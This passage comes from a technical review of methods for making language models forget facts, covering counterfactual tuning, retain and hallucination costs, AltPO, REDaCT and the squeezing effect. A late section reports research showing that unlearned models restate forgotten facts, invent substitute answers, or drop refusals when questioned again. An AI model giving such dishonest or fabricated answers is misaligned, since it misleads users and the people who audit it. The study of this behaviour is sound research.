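If unlearning the film fact lowers only the model's score for Verl, the rare fact becomes easier to recall. If it also weakens the title's link to composers in general, both facts become harder to recall.

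Measurements on related problems make the second outcome a serious risk. In *What Should LLMs Forget*, Xu and colleagues found that retained facts whose representations were closest to the forget set lost the most after unlearning. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) found a similar pattern in image classifiers and derived it mathematically for gradient ascent. In the Wikipedia experiment, gradient ascent also damaged facts in similar articles. But none of these studies selected facts overshadowed by more frequent ones, so they did not test whether the benefit of removing the more frequent fact could outweigh the damage.

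It appears that no one has published an experiment that involves unlearning a dominant fact and then testing the fact it overshadowed. In the closest work, Huang and colleagues brought out rare answers by removing connections, without unlearning the frequent fact.

An experiment of this kind could not rely on R. Suppose that unlearning reduces how often the model answers "Verl" from 95% to 5% for the film and from 80% to 20% for the play. R would rise from 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 to 0.20/0.05 = 4, although the model now makes the error much less often. Huang and colleagues also define an absolute overshadowing rate, the numerator of R, which would correctly fall from 80% to 20%. Researchers would also need to report the probability of Maren's name, because the absolute rate also falls when a model replaces Verl with a third composer.

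The developer could instead remove only the statement about Maren. After retraining without it, the model would have no information about the play's composer and would probably still answer "Verl". Testing the model with questions would give the same result before and after retraining, even though only the original model had stored the true answer.

Gradient ascent on Maren's statement might do more harm than we would expect from its rarity. Krishnan and colleagues found that rare facts are easier to remove, but the models in their controlled experiment could answer most questions about those facts before unlearning. Maren's name starts with a probability of only 10%, so the initial push on its score is proportional to 0.90, which is much closer to the push for an unseen fact than for a well-learned one. No one has tested whether the update would erase a specific memory or cause the wider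 damage seen with unseen facts.

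## Forgetting by training on invented facts

Counterfactual tuning gives a model a replacement for the forgotten answer, which gradient ascent does not, and it should avoid the refusals of harmless questions that refusal training can cause. But in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it damaged other knowledge more than either alternative and made models hallucinate more on unrelated subjects. They attribute much of the damage to contradictions among the invented texts. If they are right, unlearning can create the kind of intra-memory conflict that Pham and colleagues created on purpose.

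### Retain cost

Any method can forget more if it is allowed to do more damage, so Ye and colleagues compare methods by their retain cost:

retain cost = fall in accuracy on the retain set / fall in accuracy on the forget set

Gradient ascent lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 0.923 to 0.468 on the forget set and from 0.921 to 0.793 on the retain set. The drop on the retain set was 0.28 times the drop on the forget set (0.128 / 0.455).

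The questions come from *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 200 famous people. Its retain questions cover facts closely related to each target. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. A large drop in performance on the retain questions therefore indicates damage to neighbouring facts, not necessarily to knowledge in general.

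| Method | Llama-3-8B: forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Retain cost | Mistral-7B: retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.923 | 0.921 | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Refusal training | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| DPO towards refusals | 0.452 | 0.689 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| AltPO | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| DPO towards invented passages | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
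| Plain counterfactual tuning | 0.624 | 0.532 | 1.30 | 1.60 |

The last three methods use invented facts. Plain counterfactual tuning fine-tunes the model on invented passages about the person. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives the model a preferred text and a rejected one, and raises the probability of the preferred text relative to the other. Here the rejected text is the model's own description of the person. AltPO (Alternate Preference Optimization) applies the same idea to single questions and answers. (For DPO towards refusals on Llama, the paper prints a cost of 0.54, but its accuracy figures give 0.49.)

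All three counterfactual methods cost more than every other method on both models. On Llama, plain counterfactual tuning cost more than four times as much as gradient ascent, and AltPO cost about twice as much. On Mistral, AltPO cost about 1.6 times as much as gradient ascent.

The methods caused different amounts of forgetting, so comparing their ratios could be misleading if damage does not grow in proportion to forgetting. The original RWKU results allow a fairer comparison because two methods happened to cause equal forgetting. When Jin and colleagues updated all the weights of Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent and DPO towards invented passages both lowered the forget score from 79.6 to 41.9. The score on neighbouring facts fell from 90.7 to 79.0 with gradient ascent and to 55.2 with DPO. These figures give retain costs of 0.31 and 0.94, close to those in the table.

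However, a method's retain cost can change with how the model is trained. Jin and colleagues also tried DPO with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. With LoRA, DPO's retain cost was about 0.50, but it lowered the forget score by only 10 points.

### How invented texts contradict one another

Making a model forget a person takes many training texts, because a model trained on only one invented sentence may still give the true answer when the question changes. In RWKU, the model being unlearned generates these texts. It generates each passage separately, with nothing to keep the invented details consistent, so one passage may give King's birthplace as Beijing and another as London.

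Ye and colleagues call this an explicit conflict, in which two texts give incompatible values for the same fact. In an implicit conflict, the claims don't directly contradict each other but cannot all be true. Suppose one passage says that King's father was born in 1925, and another says that his paternal grandfather was born in 1930. Only someone who combines the two passages and knows that fathers are older than their sons will notice the problem. Checking for such conflicts gets harder as the dataset grows, since 500 passages form 124,750 pairs and some conflicts involve three or more passages.

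Contradictory passages could disturb training because they keep producing updates even after the model has fit them as well as it can. If half the passages give Beijing as the birthplace and half give London, the lowest average loss a model can reach on the birthplace is log 2, or about 0.69, which it gets by assigning each city a probability of 0.5. Each Beijing passage still raises Beijing's score and lowers London's, and each London passage does the reverse with equal force. These updates cancel on average, but they continue for as long as training does. If every passage gives Beijing, the loss can approach zero and the updates shrink with it.

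### Measuring whether passages pull against each other

To look for this effect, Ye and colleagues calculated the gradient of the loss for each passage and compared the gradients in pairs using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When it is negative, a small training step on one passage makes the model worse at predicting the other.

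Fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages about a person had a negative similarity, compared with nearly half of the pairs of original invented passages. The researchers then wrote invented passages that agreed with one another. Almost no pairs of these passages had a negative similarity, and their average similarity was 0.694.

The contrast is large, but contradiction may not be its only cause. The similarities of the original invented passages centre on zero, and about half would be negative even if the passages were unrelated, because two random directions are equally likely to have a slightly negative or slightly positive similarity. Passages that mostly discuss different invented events could produce this pattern without contradicting each other. The consistent passages all repeat the same short list of invented details, which would raise their similarity even if contradictions did no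 harm.

Gradients are uninformative at the start of LoRA training, so before comparing invented passages with true ones, the researchers trained the model for 100 steps on other invented passages. This may have made the gradients from the true passages more alike, since they would all push the model back towards the facts it had started to lose. A better control would compare two sets of invented passages with the same topics and variety of wording, only one of which contained contradictions.

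### Unlearning with consistent inventions

To write the consistent passages, Ye and colleagues first extracted facts about each person, such as birth date, birthplace, education and family. A language model replaced these with a single set of false values that agreed with each other. For example, if the false birthplace was Beijing, the country was China. The model then wrote 500 passages from this profile. Ye and colleagues used a program to search each passage for the listed details, and replaced any passage that didn't match the profile.

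They mixed these passages with the original contradictory ones in six proportions and used each mixture for plain counterfactual tuning of Llama-3-8B. The declines in retain performance below are calculated from the scores before unlearning, which were 0.923 on the forget set and 0.921 on the retain set.

| Share of consistent passages | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Retain cost | MMLU | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
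|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.80 | 0.634 | 0.510 | 0.475 |
| 25% | 0.479 | 0.562 | 0.81 | 0.630 | 0.508 | 0.484 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.82 | 0.629 | 0.503 | 0.476 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.77 | 0.625 | 0.503 | 0.482 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.69 | 0.629 | 0.508 | 0.478 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.65 | 0.623 | 0.513 | 0.441 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that even a small share of contradictory passages spoils unlearning, and that diluting them may not be enough. The forget scores support this, staying close to 0.5 until the last contradictory passages are gone, but the retain scores do not. Retain accuracy rose from 0.562 to 0.634 between 25% and 90%, and about 70% of the total reduction in damage to retain accuracy had occurred by 90%. Dilution therefore seems to have protected neighbouring facts even though it did not improve forgetting.

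They also say the improvement at 100% came without collateral damage, because retain accuracy was about the same as at 0%. Compared with the 90% mixture, however, fully consistent data made the model forget more but also lowered retain accuracy by 0.068. All the runs used the same random seed, so the experiment did not measure how much these scores would vary by chance.

Removing the contradictions among the invented facts lowered the damage on the retain set from 0.80 to 0.65, still more than twice the 0.28 for gradient ascent. Those contradictions can therefore explain only part of the damage. Some of the rest may come from conflict with what the model already knows. A profile that moves King's birth to China can be internally consistent and still contradict true facts about his family and books, some of which the retain set may test.

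The training setup may matter more than the contradictions. Plain counterfactual tuning on contradictory passages has a retain cost of 0.80 here but 1.30 in the comparison of methods, although both use the same model, benchmark and type of data. The paper does not explain this difference of 0.50, which is more than three times the gain from making the passages consistent.

The consistent passages may also have worked better because they stated the false details more plainly. Slocum and colleagues tested consistency and directness separately when they implanted false claims. They started with poor documents that contradicted the intended story, referred to it only vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent substantially strengthened the model's acceptance of the claims, and so did making them more direct. Making them more realistic had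 much less effect. This supports the idea that consistency helps a false fact replace a true one, but it also suggests that the plainer wording of the new passages helped.

General-knowledge scores were lower with consistent data than with contradictory data. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was slightly lower, and the score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell from 0.475 to 0.441. Jin and colleagues measured 0.535 on TriviaQA for the same model before unlearning, so contradictory data probably lowered the score too, but by less.

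### Hallucination spillover

Training on invented facts rewards a model for stating falsehoods, and the model might start stating them on other subjects too. Ye and colleagues call this hallucination spillover and compare it to the way refusal training can make a model refuse harmless requests. They tested for it with HaluEval, a set of general questions with ChatGPT answers that people have checked for hallucinations. The table shows the share of answers without hallucination.

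| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.708 | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.772 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.795 |
| Refusal training | 0.851 | 0.764 |
| DPO towards refusals | 0.918 | 0.715 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.566 |
| DPO towards invented passages | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| Plain counterfactual tuning | 0.382 | 0.706 |

On Llama, every counterfactual method lowered the share by at least 0.25, while gradient ascent and NPO lowered it by about 0.05. Refusal training appears to make Llama more truthful, but Ye and colleagues suspect that the share rose on HaluEval only because the model refused more questions. On Mistral, refusal training lowered the share.

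The Mistral results are less uniform in another way. Plain counterfactual tuning lowered the share by 0.113, hardly more than the 0.104 for DPO towards refusals. But it also forgot very little on Mistral, and the researchers allow for this with a second ratio:

hallucination cost = fall in the share of answers without hallucination / fall in accuracy on the forget set

On Mistral, the hallucination cost was 0.77 for plain counterfactual tuning, 0.43 for DPO towards refusals and 0.09 for gradient ascent. On Llama, it was 0.40 for AltPO and 0.11 for gradient ascent. The paper gives 1.235 for plain counterfactual tuning on Llama, but the figures it reports work out to 0.326 / 0.299 = 1.09, which is still the highest.

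Jin and colleagues noticed a similar effect in 2024. They compared unlearning methods at the same level of forgetting. Training Llama with DPO to prefer invented passages lowered its TriviaQA score from 53.5 to 25.8, while gradient ascent lowered it only to 52.5. They suggested that DPO had rewarded the model for fabrication.

A rise in wrong answers does not prove that a model has developed a habit of making up answers. Ye and colleagues distinguish spillover from ordinary forgetting, but their formal definition of spillover covers any increase in the probability that a model departs from the correct answer, including an increase caused by losing the relevant facts.

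Learning new facts can have this effect even when nobody is trying to replace old ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) fine-tuned a model on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it did not. Accuracy on held-out questions reached 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. Without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable. Invented facts about Stephen King are both false and new to a model, so either property could cause the damage. An experiment could separate the two by training one model on false claims about famous people and another on equally unfamiliar but true claims, then testing both on HaluEval.

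If unfamiliar facts cause harm partly because they are new, training on familiar facts alongside them should help. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* found that the harm grew much faster when the researchers removed known facts of the same type from the training data than when they kept them.

It is unclear whether consistent inventions reduce spillover, because Ye and colleagues do not report HaluEval results for them. The closest evidence is the TruthfulQA score in the table of mixtures, which measures whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. Switching from contradictory to consistent data hardly changed this score, from 0.510 to 0.513, and made the TriviaQA score worse. There is little reason to expect an improvement, since training on consistent falsehoods still rewards the model for saying something untrue.

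### The case for invented answers

Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (AltPO) that a model needs to learn what to say in place of the forgotten answer. They observed that suppression alone often produced nonsense. Using DPO to train the model to say "I don't know" was unstable, which they attribute to that reply being far from the model's usual answers, so the weights have to change more. A plausible false answer in the model's own style should need a smaller change.

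AltPO asks the model for several alternative answers to each question in the forget set. Let r_f be the probability of the true answer divided by its value in the original model, and r_a the same ratio for an alternative answer. AltPO minimises the average of:

(2/β) · log(1 + (r_f / r_a)^β)

This is the NPO loss with r_f / r_a in place of r. Training can lower this loss by making the true answer less likely, the alternative more likely, or both. A second term trains the model on the retain set.

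Mekala and colleagues tested AltPO on TOFU's invented authors with Llama-2-7B. Unlearning 10% of the authors left the model's utility score, which combines results on the remaining authors, real authors and world facts, unchanged at 0.62. The researchers measured forgetting with a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one retrained without those authors. A p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two, and AltPO's was 0.74. Without the part of the loss that lowers the probability of the true answer, the p-value was about 10⁻¹², so learning the alternatives did not by itself remove the old knowledge. This may be why plain counterfactual tuning, which has no such part, removed so little knowledge in the comparison of methods.

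AltPO also deliberately trains a model on several different answers to the same question, which are explicit conflicts by the definition of Ye and colleagues. Mekala and colleagues wanted several answers because a model trained on only one would repeat it confidently and spread misinformation. The p-value was 0.06 with one alternative answer per question, 0.10 with two, 0.74 with five, and 0.25 with ten.

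The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of success. A model that was never trained on an invented author has no settled answer for that author's birthplace, so an unlearned model resembles it more closely if it spreads probability over several cities. RWKU's forget score measures only whether the model gives the true answer, and training on one consistent replacement may be the most reliable way to displace that answer. Even by RWKU's standard, though, contradictory answers did not put AltPO at a disadvantage. Its retain cost on Llama was 0.61, slightly below the 0.65 for plain counterfactual tuning on fully consistent passages.

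AltPO may have done worse on RWKU than on TOFU because it lacked a retain set. Mekala and colleagues trained with one, but RWKU does not supply one, and Ye and colleagues do not mention a retain term when they describe AltPO. If they left it out, they tested the method without its main protection for other knowledge.

AltPO and NPO perform about equally well when every method can use a retain set. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU with a smaller Llama model. AltPO scored 0.63 for forgetting and 0.95 for utility, against 0.52 and 0.99 for NPO. Both scored 0.06 for privacy, a measure of how well they hide whether the model ever trained on the forgotten text. Because the overall score is a harmonic mean, the low privacy scores pulled both methods down to 0.15, far below the 0.53 of the best method, SimNPO. Dorna and colleagues note that other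 ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings.

A later paper, *CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026), reports much better results with invented answers. It studies reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering and can reveal forgotten facts in those steps. The original model generates a false answer and a chain of reasoning that leads to it. In each round of training, the researchers sample a response from the current model and train the model to prefer the invented one. Because the rejected response comes from the current model, the training targets whatever the model still reveals.

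The test of CiPO used 260 questions about public figures, half to forget and half to retain. In a model with 8 billion weights, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on the forget questions and rose from 0.79 to 0.81 on the retain questions, so the retain cost was slightly below zero. Gradient ascent and NPO had retain costs of about 0.82 and 1.31, the reverse of the ranking on RWKU. But CiPO also trains on the retain set, which supplied the retain questions for the test. The result therefore shows that CiPO can protect facts developers list in advance, but leaves open whether it spares neighbouring facts they didn't list.

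The replacement answers can be vague instead of false. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains models on deliberately vague answers. When a user asks how to contact an invented person, the model replies that fans can use "conventional electronic communication channels", without making up an address. On TOFU, models trained this way forgot 81% of the targeted answers and kept 98% of the others, while the best version of NPO forgot all of the targeted answers but kept only 54% of the others. ReLearn also trained on the retain set and on general questions. Vague answers should cause fewer contradictions than invented details, and they give the model less practice in fabrication.

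All of these replacements take extra work to prepare, because they have to be chosen and checked. Ye and colleagues also count the need for a language model to write the training texts as a drawback that only counterfactual methods have. In RWKU, however, gradient ascent too trains on text that the model has generated about the person.

Neither CiPO nor ReLearn resolves the concern about spillover. Both papers test general ability with MMLU and school mathematics problems, and their methods lowered those scores only a little. But MMLU also stayed between 0.62 and 0.63 in the experiment with mixtures, and the same kind of tuning had nearly halved Llama's score on HaluEval. A model can keep its performance on multiple-choice questions and still invent more when it writes its own answers.

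## What a model says after it has been made to forget

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU don't specify what a model should say instead of the forgotten answer. When a user asks about the removed fact, the model may paraphrase the old answer, invent a new one, output gibberish or say that it doesn't know. A test that checks only for the true answer gives the last three responses the same score, even though an invented answer, unlike an admission of ignorance, can mislead a user.

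### Words that lose their influence

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, measured how much each word in a question contributes to the answer before and after unlearning. (Qingjie Zhang led this study. Other researchers named Zhang led the studies of overshadowing and NPO.) The contribution of a word x to an answer y is:

C(x, y) = log p(y | question) − log p(y | question without x)

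For answers of several tokens, the log-probabilities are averaged. In the earlier example, "stage" triples the probability of Ilse Maren's name, so its contribution is ln 3, or about 1.10. CoDA, the decoding method for overshadowed facts, uses the same kind of difference.

The researchers call the words with the largest contributions key words. They counted a model as still focusing on the right words if a question's key words after unlearning overlapped enough with those behind the original correct answer. They applied six unlearning methods to models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The table shows how often the models kept this focus, averaged over the methods.

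| Material to forget | Answer still correct | Answer no longer correct |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 69.6% | 35.4% |
| Harry Potter books | 49.6% | 28.2% |
| Hazardous biology (multiple choice) | 24.3% | 18.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning seems to work by disrupting the model's focus on key words. The news results fit this best. But on the biology questions, the focus had shifted for about three quarters of the answers that were still correct, so a shift in focus is not enough to make a model lose an answer. A shift isn't always necessary either, since models unlearned with RMU kept the right focus on 57% of the news questions they no longer answered correctly.

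The measurement may also exaggerate the gap. After unlearning, the researchers calculated the key words for whatever the model now answered, and a new answer may depend on different words. Suppose unlearning reduces Maren's probability to 0.03 with "stage" and 0.01 without it. The word still triples her probability, so its contribution to her name is unchanged. But if the model now answers "Anders Pell", and "stage" has no effect on that name, it will look as if "stage" no longer matters. Measuring contributions to the original answer both times would avoid this problem. The researchers also set the thresholds for key words by searching for values that separated correct answers from incorrect ones, which favours a large gap.

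### How far the likeness to overshadowing goes

Overshadowing and unlearning can both leave the relevant words in a question with too little influence on the answer. The model may still contain the knowledge in both cases, and much of what the models in this study appeared to have forgotten could be recovered.

But overshadowing and unlearning differ in which words lose their influence. When "stage" fails to select Maren, the other words still lead the model to a composer, Tomas Verl. After unlearning, even the words that indicate what kind of answer is needed can lose their influence. This doesn't always happen. One model that had correctly given the pay rise for nurses in Scotland as 6.5% answered 7% after unlearning, which is wrong but still a percentage. But when asked for the deadline to apply for a voting certificate, a model answered "100km (about 62 miles) deep and 40km wide". Asked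 what Israel called the area it had occupied in southern Lebanon, a model answered "17 March".

When unlearning went too far, no word in the question had much influence, and the model answered every question with nonsense. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which penalises common words such as "when" and "did" along with the words that identify the fact. An overshadowed model does not have this general damage and still answers the frequent question correctly.

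In overshadowing, a competing fact keeps the distinguishing word from gaining enough influence during training. Unlearning weakens influence the word already had, even without a competing fact. If there is one, the model may give it as the answer instead, depending on which answers gain the probability that the original answer lost.

### Where the probability goes

The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so lowering one must raise others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, found that much of the lost probability goes to answers the model already considered likely. They call this the squeezing effect. (Kemou Li led this study, which is separate from the earlier ones on formal texts and attention heads.)

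A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose training could adjust each token's raw score separately. One step of gradient ascent would lower the target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the target's probability, and raise every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. Here is an invented example with a step size of 1.

| Next token | Before | Change in score | After |
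|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 60% | −0.4 | 44% |
| First alternative | 30% | +0.3 | 44% |
| Second alternative | 10% | +0.1 | 12% |

The stronger alternative gains 14 percentage points and the weaker one gains 2. The stronger one was three times as probable as the weaker one at the start and is 3.7 times as probable at the end.

The most likely alternatives to a whole sentence are often paraphrases of it. Li and colleagues used NPO to make a Llama model with 1 billion weights forget some of TOFU's invented authors. One of them, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, the probability of the original answer fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and a score for word overlap with it fell from 1.00 to 0.20. By these measures the model had forgotten most of the answer, but it still replied, "She mainly writes in English."

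To see whether this was typical, the researchers collected many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. A second language model judged the most likely fifth to be closest in meaning to the original answers. Answers from the model unlearned with NPO were almost as close, and much closer than those from a model retrained without data on the authors. Gradient ascent also raised the probability of the most likely alternatives at first, but that probability fell again as the model broke down, in one case repeating the word "always".

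Their remedy is to make the model unlearn its own confident answers too. One version penalises the most likely alternatives to each token, and the other adds whole answers sampled from the model to the forget set. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to forget 5% of the authors, the second version scored 0.60 on a combined measure of forgetting and utility, compared with 0.53 for NPO and 0.62 for the retrained model. At 10%, it hardly improved on NPO (0.64 against 0.63). At 1%, it scored 0.49 against NPO's 0.44, but the retrained model scored much higher, at 0.62.

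Li and colleagues also had a language model rate the new answers for naturalness and for difference from the original. Neither rating depends on whether the new answer is true, so a fluent, made-up answer could get the top score on both.

In the thought experiment about removing a dominant fact, the squeezing effect makes it more plausible that the rare fact would emerge. When gradient ascent lowers Verl's score for the play, Maren's name should get the largest upward push because it is the most likely alternative. Damage to the title's link with composers in general could still outweigh that push. If the developer suppresses Maren instead, most of her lost probability should go to Verl, so unlearning an overshadowed fact could strengthen the overshadowing.

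### Why connected facts can survive or suffer

*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* examines whether anyone can predict which answers will survive unlearning. The researchers built one graph from the Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators. Each graph links entities, such as people and places, that appear together in the text. A question's entanglement score is the sum, over all the entities it names, of:

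number of mentions × 0.85^h

Here h is the number of links between the entity and the nearest central figure in a chosen set. A question that mentions one central figure and one entity two links away scores 1 + 0.85² = 1.72.

This score can be computed before unlearning because, unlike the Wikipedia experiment's measures of separation inside the network, it depends only on the question and the source text. But it also rises with the number of names in the question, so a high score may partly reflect how many clues the question gives.

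The study compared two unlearning methods in four models with 2.7 to 13 billion weights. WHP, named after the 2023 paper *Who's Harry Potter*, trains a model to continue text about the subject generically. The other method combines gradient ascent with a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on retained text close to the original predictions. In the table, a positive number means a higher score goes with more correct answers or more invention.

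| Model | Correlation with factual recall | Regression coefficient for invention |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 | −0.87 |
| After WHP | +0.16 to +0.33 | −0.24 |
| After gradient ascent with the penalty | −0.14 to −0.25 | +0.58 |

Before unlearning, the models recalled facts better when the question had a higher score. WHP weakened this relationship, while gradient ascent reversed it in all eight combinations of model and subject. After gradient ascent, the models were most likely to stop giving the true answer, and to make up another, on the questions with the highest scores.

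The researchers attribute the difference to what each method changes. They think WHP overrides the output but leaves the connections between facts intact, so well-connected facts remain easier to retrieve, whereas gradient ascent changes weights that many facts in the forget set share. Each update for one fact then disrupts the others, and the best-connected facts are disrupted most. If unlearning reduced all recall by a similar amount, the correlation would shrink towards zero but would not become negative.

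Another possible explanation is that central figures appear more often in the forget set, so gradient ascent may train the model to forget them more often. This could help reconcile the result with that of Krishnan and colleagues, who found frequent facts harder to remove. Their forget sets for frequent and rare people were the same size, whereas here the forget set covered a whole subject. But the two studies also measured different things, since a fact can be frequent without involving many other entities.

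The researchers also trained classifiers to predict whether an answer would be factual. The best achieved an AUC of 0.834, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen factual answer above a randomly chosen non-factual one. Guessing gives 0.5. However, the classifiers received not only the entanglement score but also the unlearning method, the model size, and the subject and style of the question. A third of the answers also came from models before unlearning, and those answers were correct much more often.

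A simpler classifier trained on one subject and tested on the other reached only 0.65 to 0.69. Individual entanglement measures reached about 0.51, though this may be partly because positive and negative relationships cancel out when the data are pooled. The score therefore seems most useful to someone who already knows which unlearning method they will use.

### How often invention replaces the answer

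In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) studied a reasoning model with 8 billion weights that had learned about TOFU's fictional authors, and counted the kinds of answer it gave after unlearning. Another language model labelled each answer as a leak, an invention, a refusal or gibberish. The table converts their published rates into numbers of answers to 400 questions about the 10% of authors that the model was meant to forget.

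| Method | Leaked the fact | Invented an answer | Refused | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 324 | 72 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on the retain set | 359 | 39 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other predictions | 308 | 85 | 3 | 4 |
| Refusal training | 334 | 26 | 28 | 12 |
| R²MU, a version of RMU for reasoning models | 0 | 1 | 2 | 397 |
| REDaCT | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

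On this forget set and one half its size, models trained with the three versions of gradient ascent leaked the fact in most of their answers. When they didn't leak it, they invented an answer more than 92% of the time. Because leaks were so common, inventions made up only 10 to 23% of all answers. The leaks may be unusually common because the researchers applied gradient ascent only to the model's reasoning steps and not to its final answers.

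Refusal training did not prevent this, as the model refused only 28 of the 400 questions. R²MU leaked nothing, but its output was almost always gibberish. A score that measured only forgetting would rank R²MU equal to REDaCT.

### Stopping a leak during reasoning

REDaCT, Maccoby and Wang's own method, leaves the model's weights unchanged and intervenes while it answers:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer.
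2. A small classifier checks each sentence of the reasoning for forgotten facts.
3. At the first leak, the system deletes that sentence and everything after it.
4. It inserts a short sequence of learned vectors, and the model continues from there.
5. The system checks the new text in the same way.

The vectors work like extra words in the prompt, although they do not correspond to real words. To train them, the researchers minimise:

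refusal loss + max(0, 5 − leak loss) + max(0, ordinary reasoning loss − 1)

A loss is high when the model gives a continuation low probability, so the first term makes a refusal more likely. The second makes the leaking text less likely until its loss reaches 5, and then has no further effect. The third keeps ordinary reasoning about other authors reasonably likely, but has no further effect once the loss on that reasoning falls to 1, so that such reasoning does not become more likely than the refusal.

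REDaCT increased response time by 5.9% on the 400 questions, since the new continuation was only a short refusal, and by 0.8% on questions about other authors. The model's utility score fell from 0.787 to 0.786. When Maccoby and Wang asked indirect questions that each drew on several forgotten facts, the model still refused 93 to 100% of them, depending on the forget set.

The main drawback is that the model still holds the information. Anyone who can run the original weights without the classifier can obtain it, so REDaCT would not satisfy a request to erase data from the model itself. The developer also needs examples of the forbidden facts to train the classifier. All the tests used invented authors and models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

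REDaCT stops the model from stating chosen facts, but it does not check whether the model's other statements are true, so it can also miss false answers caused by overshadowing. Suppose the forget set contains the fact that Maren wrote the play's music, but the model answers "Tomas Verl". If Maren's name does not come up in the reasoning, the classifier has no leak to detect, and the false answer reaches the user.

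### Testing whether a refusal is honest

After unlearning, an honest model should admit that it lacks the forgotten knowledge, and should keep to that admission if the user asks again. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) count three kinds of response as dishonest: confidently restating the forgotten fact, inventing a substitute, and refusing at first but then abandoning the refusal. Despite the title, their definition concerns the model's outputs and does not require an intention to deceive.

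Researchers made models forget hazardous biology, then asked them roughly 1,200 questions about it. When a model refused to answer, they asked whether it was really sure that it didn't know. In a separate multiple-choice test, they added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Model | Refused at first | Refused and kept to it | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
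| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 7.2% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 9.2% |

BLUR is a variant of RMU designed to protect other knowledge better, and ReVa is Gu and colleagues' own method. RMU alone removed the targeted knowledge well but almost never made the model refuse to answer. Refusal training after RMU produced many refusals, but the model abandoned more than half of them at the follow-up question. Refusal training without RMU often made the model answer "I don't know", but it still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same material because it had learned to withhold the knowledge.

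Gradient ascent and NPO seemed to do best on the multiple-choice test, where the models often picked "I don't know". Gu and colleagues then replaced that option with "I like the weather in California", and the models picked it about as often. The models had favoured the fifth position, whatever text was there. When the researchers shuffled the options, a model trained with NPO chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the California sentence 18% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

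ReVa works like RMU but moves the model's internal vectors towards a direction associated with refusal instead of a random one. The researchers found this direction by recording the vectors of an already unlearned model on 20 questions it declined to answer. Training took about 6 minutes on two GPUs, compared with 4 minutes for RMU and 211 for refusal training.

ReVa's refusals did not carry over to multiple-choice questions, where the model chose "I don't know" only 7 to 9% of the time. The model also gave no refusal on more than a third of the open questions. Gu and colleagues did not extensively test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

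The follow-up question takes a yes or no answer, and "yes" counts as keeping to the refusal, so a model that tends to say "yes" will look consistent whether or not it is. A separate test, in which the model judges whether its own earlier answer was reasonable, also rewards "yes". The three models that refused most often rank in the same order on both tests. They agreed with 83, 91 and 95% of their own answers, and kept to 41, 75 and 98% of their refusals. A follow-up question for which "no" is the consistent answer would show how much of ReVa's advantage comes from a tendency to say "yes".

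### Removing attention from the key words

Attention shifting deliberately weakens the influence of key words, which Zhang and colleagues observed as a side effect of other methods. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, first mask each word in the forget set and measure how much the model's uncertainty changes. They treat the words with the largest effect as carrying the fact. For each attention head, they then calculate a new target in which those words receive less attention:

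new attention = a · (1 − λ) / total

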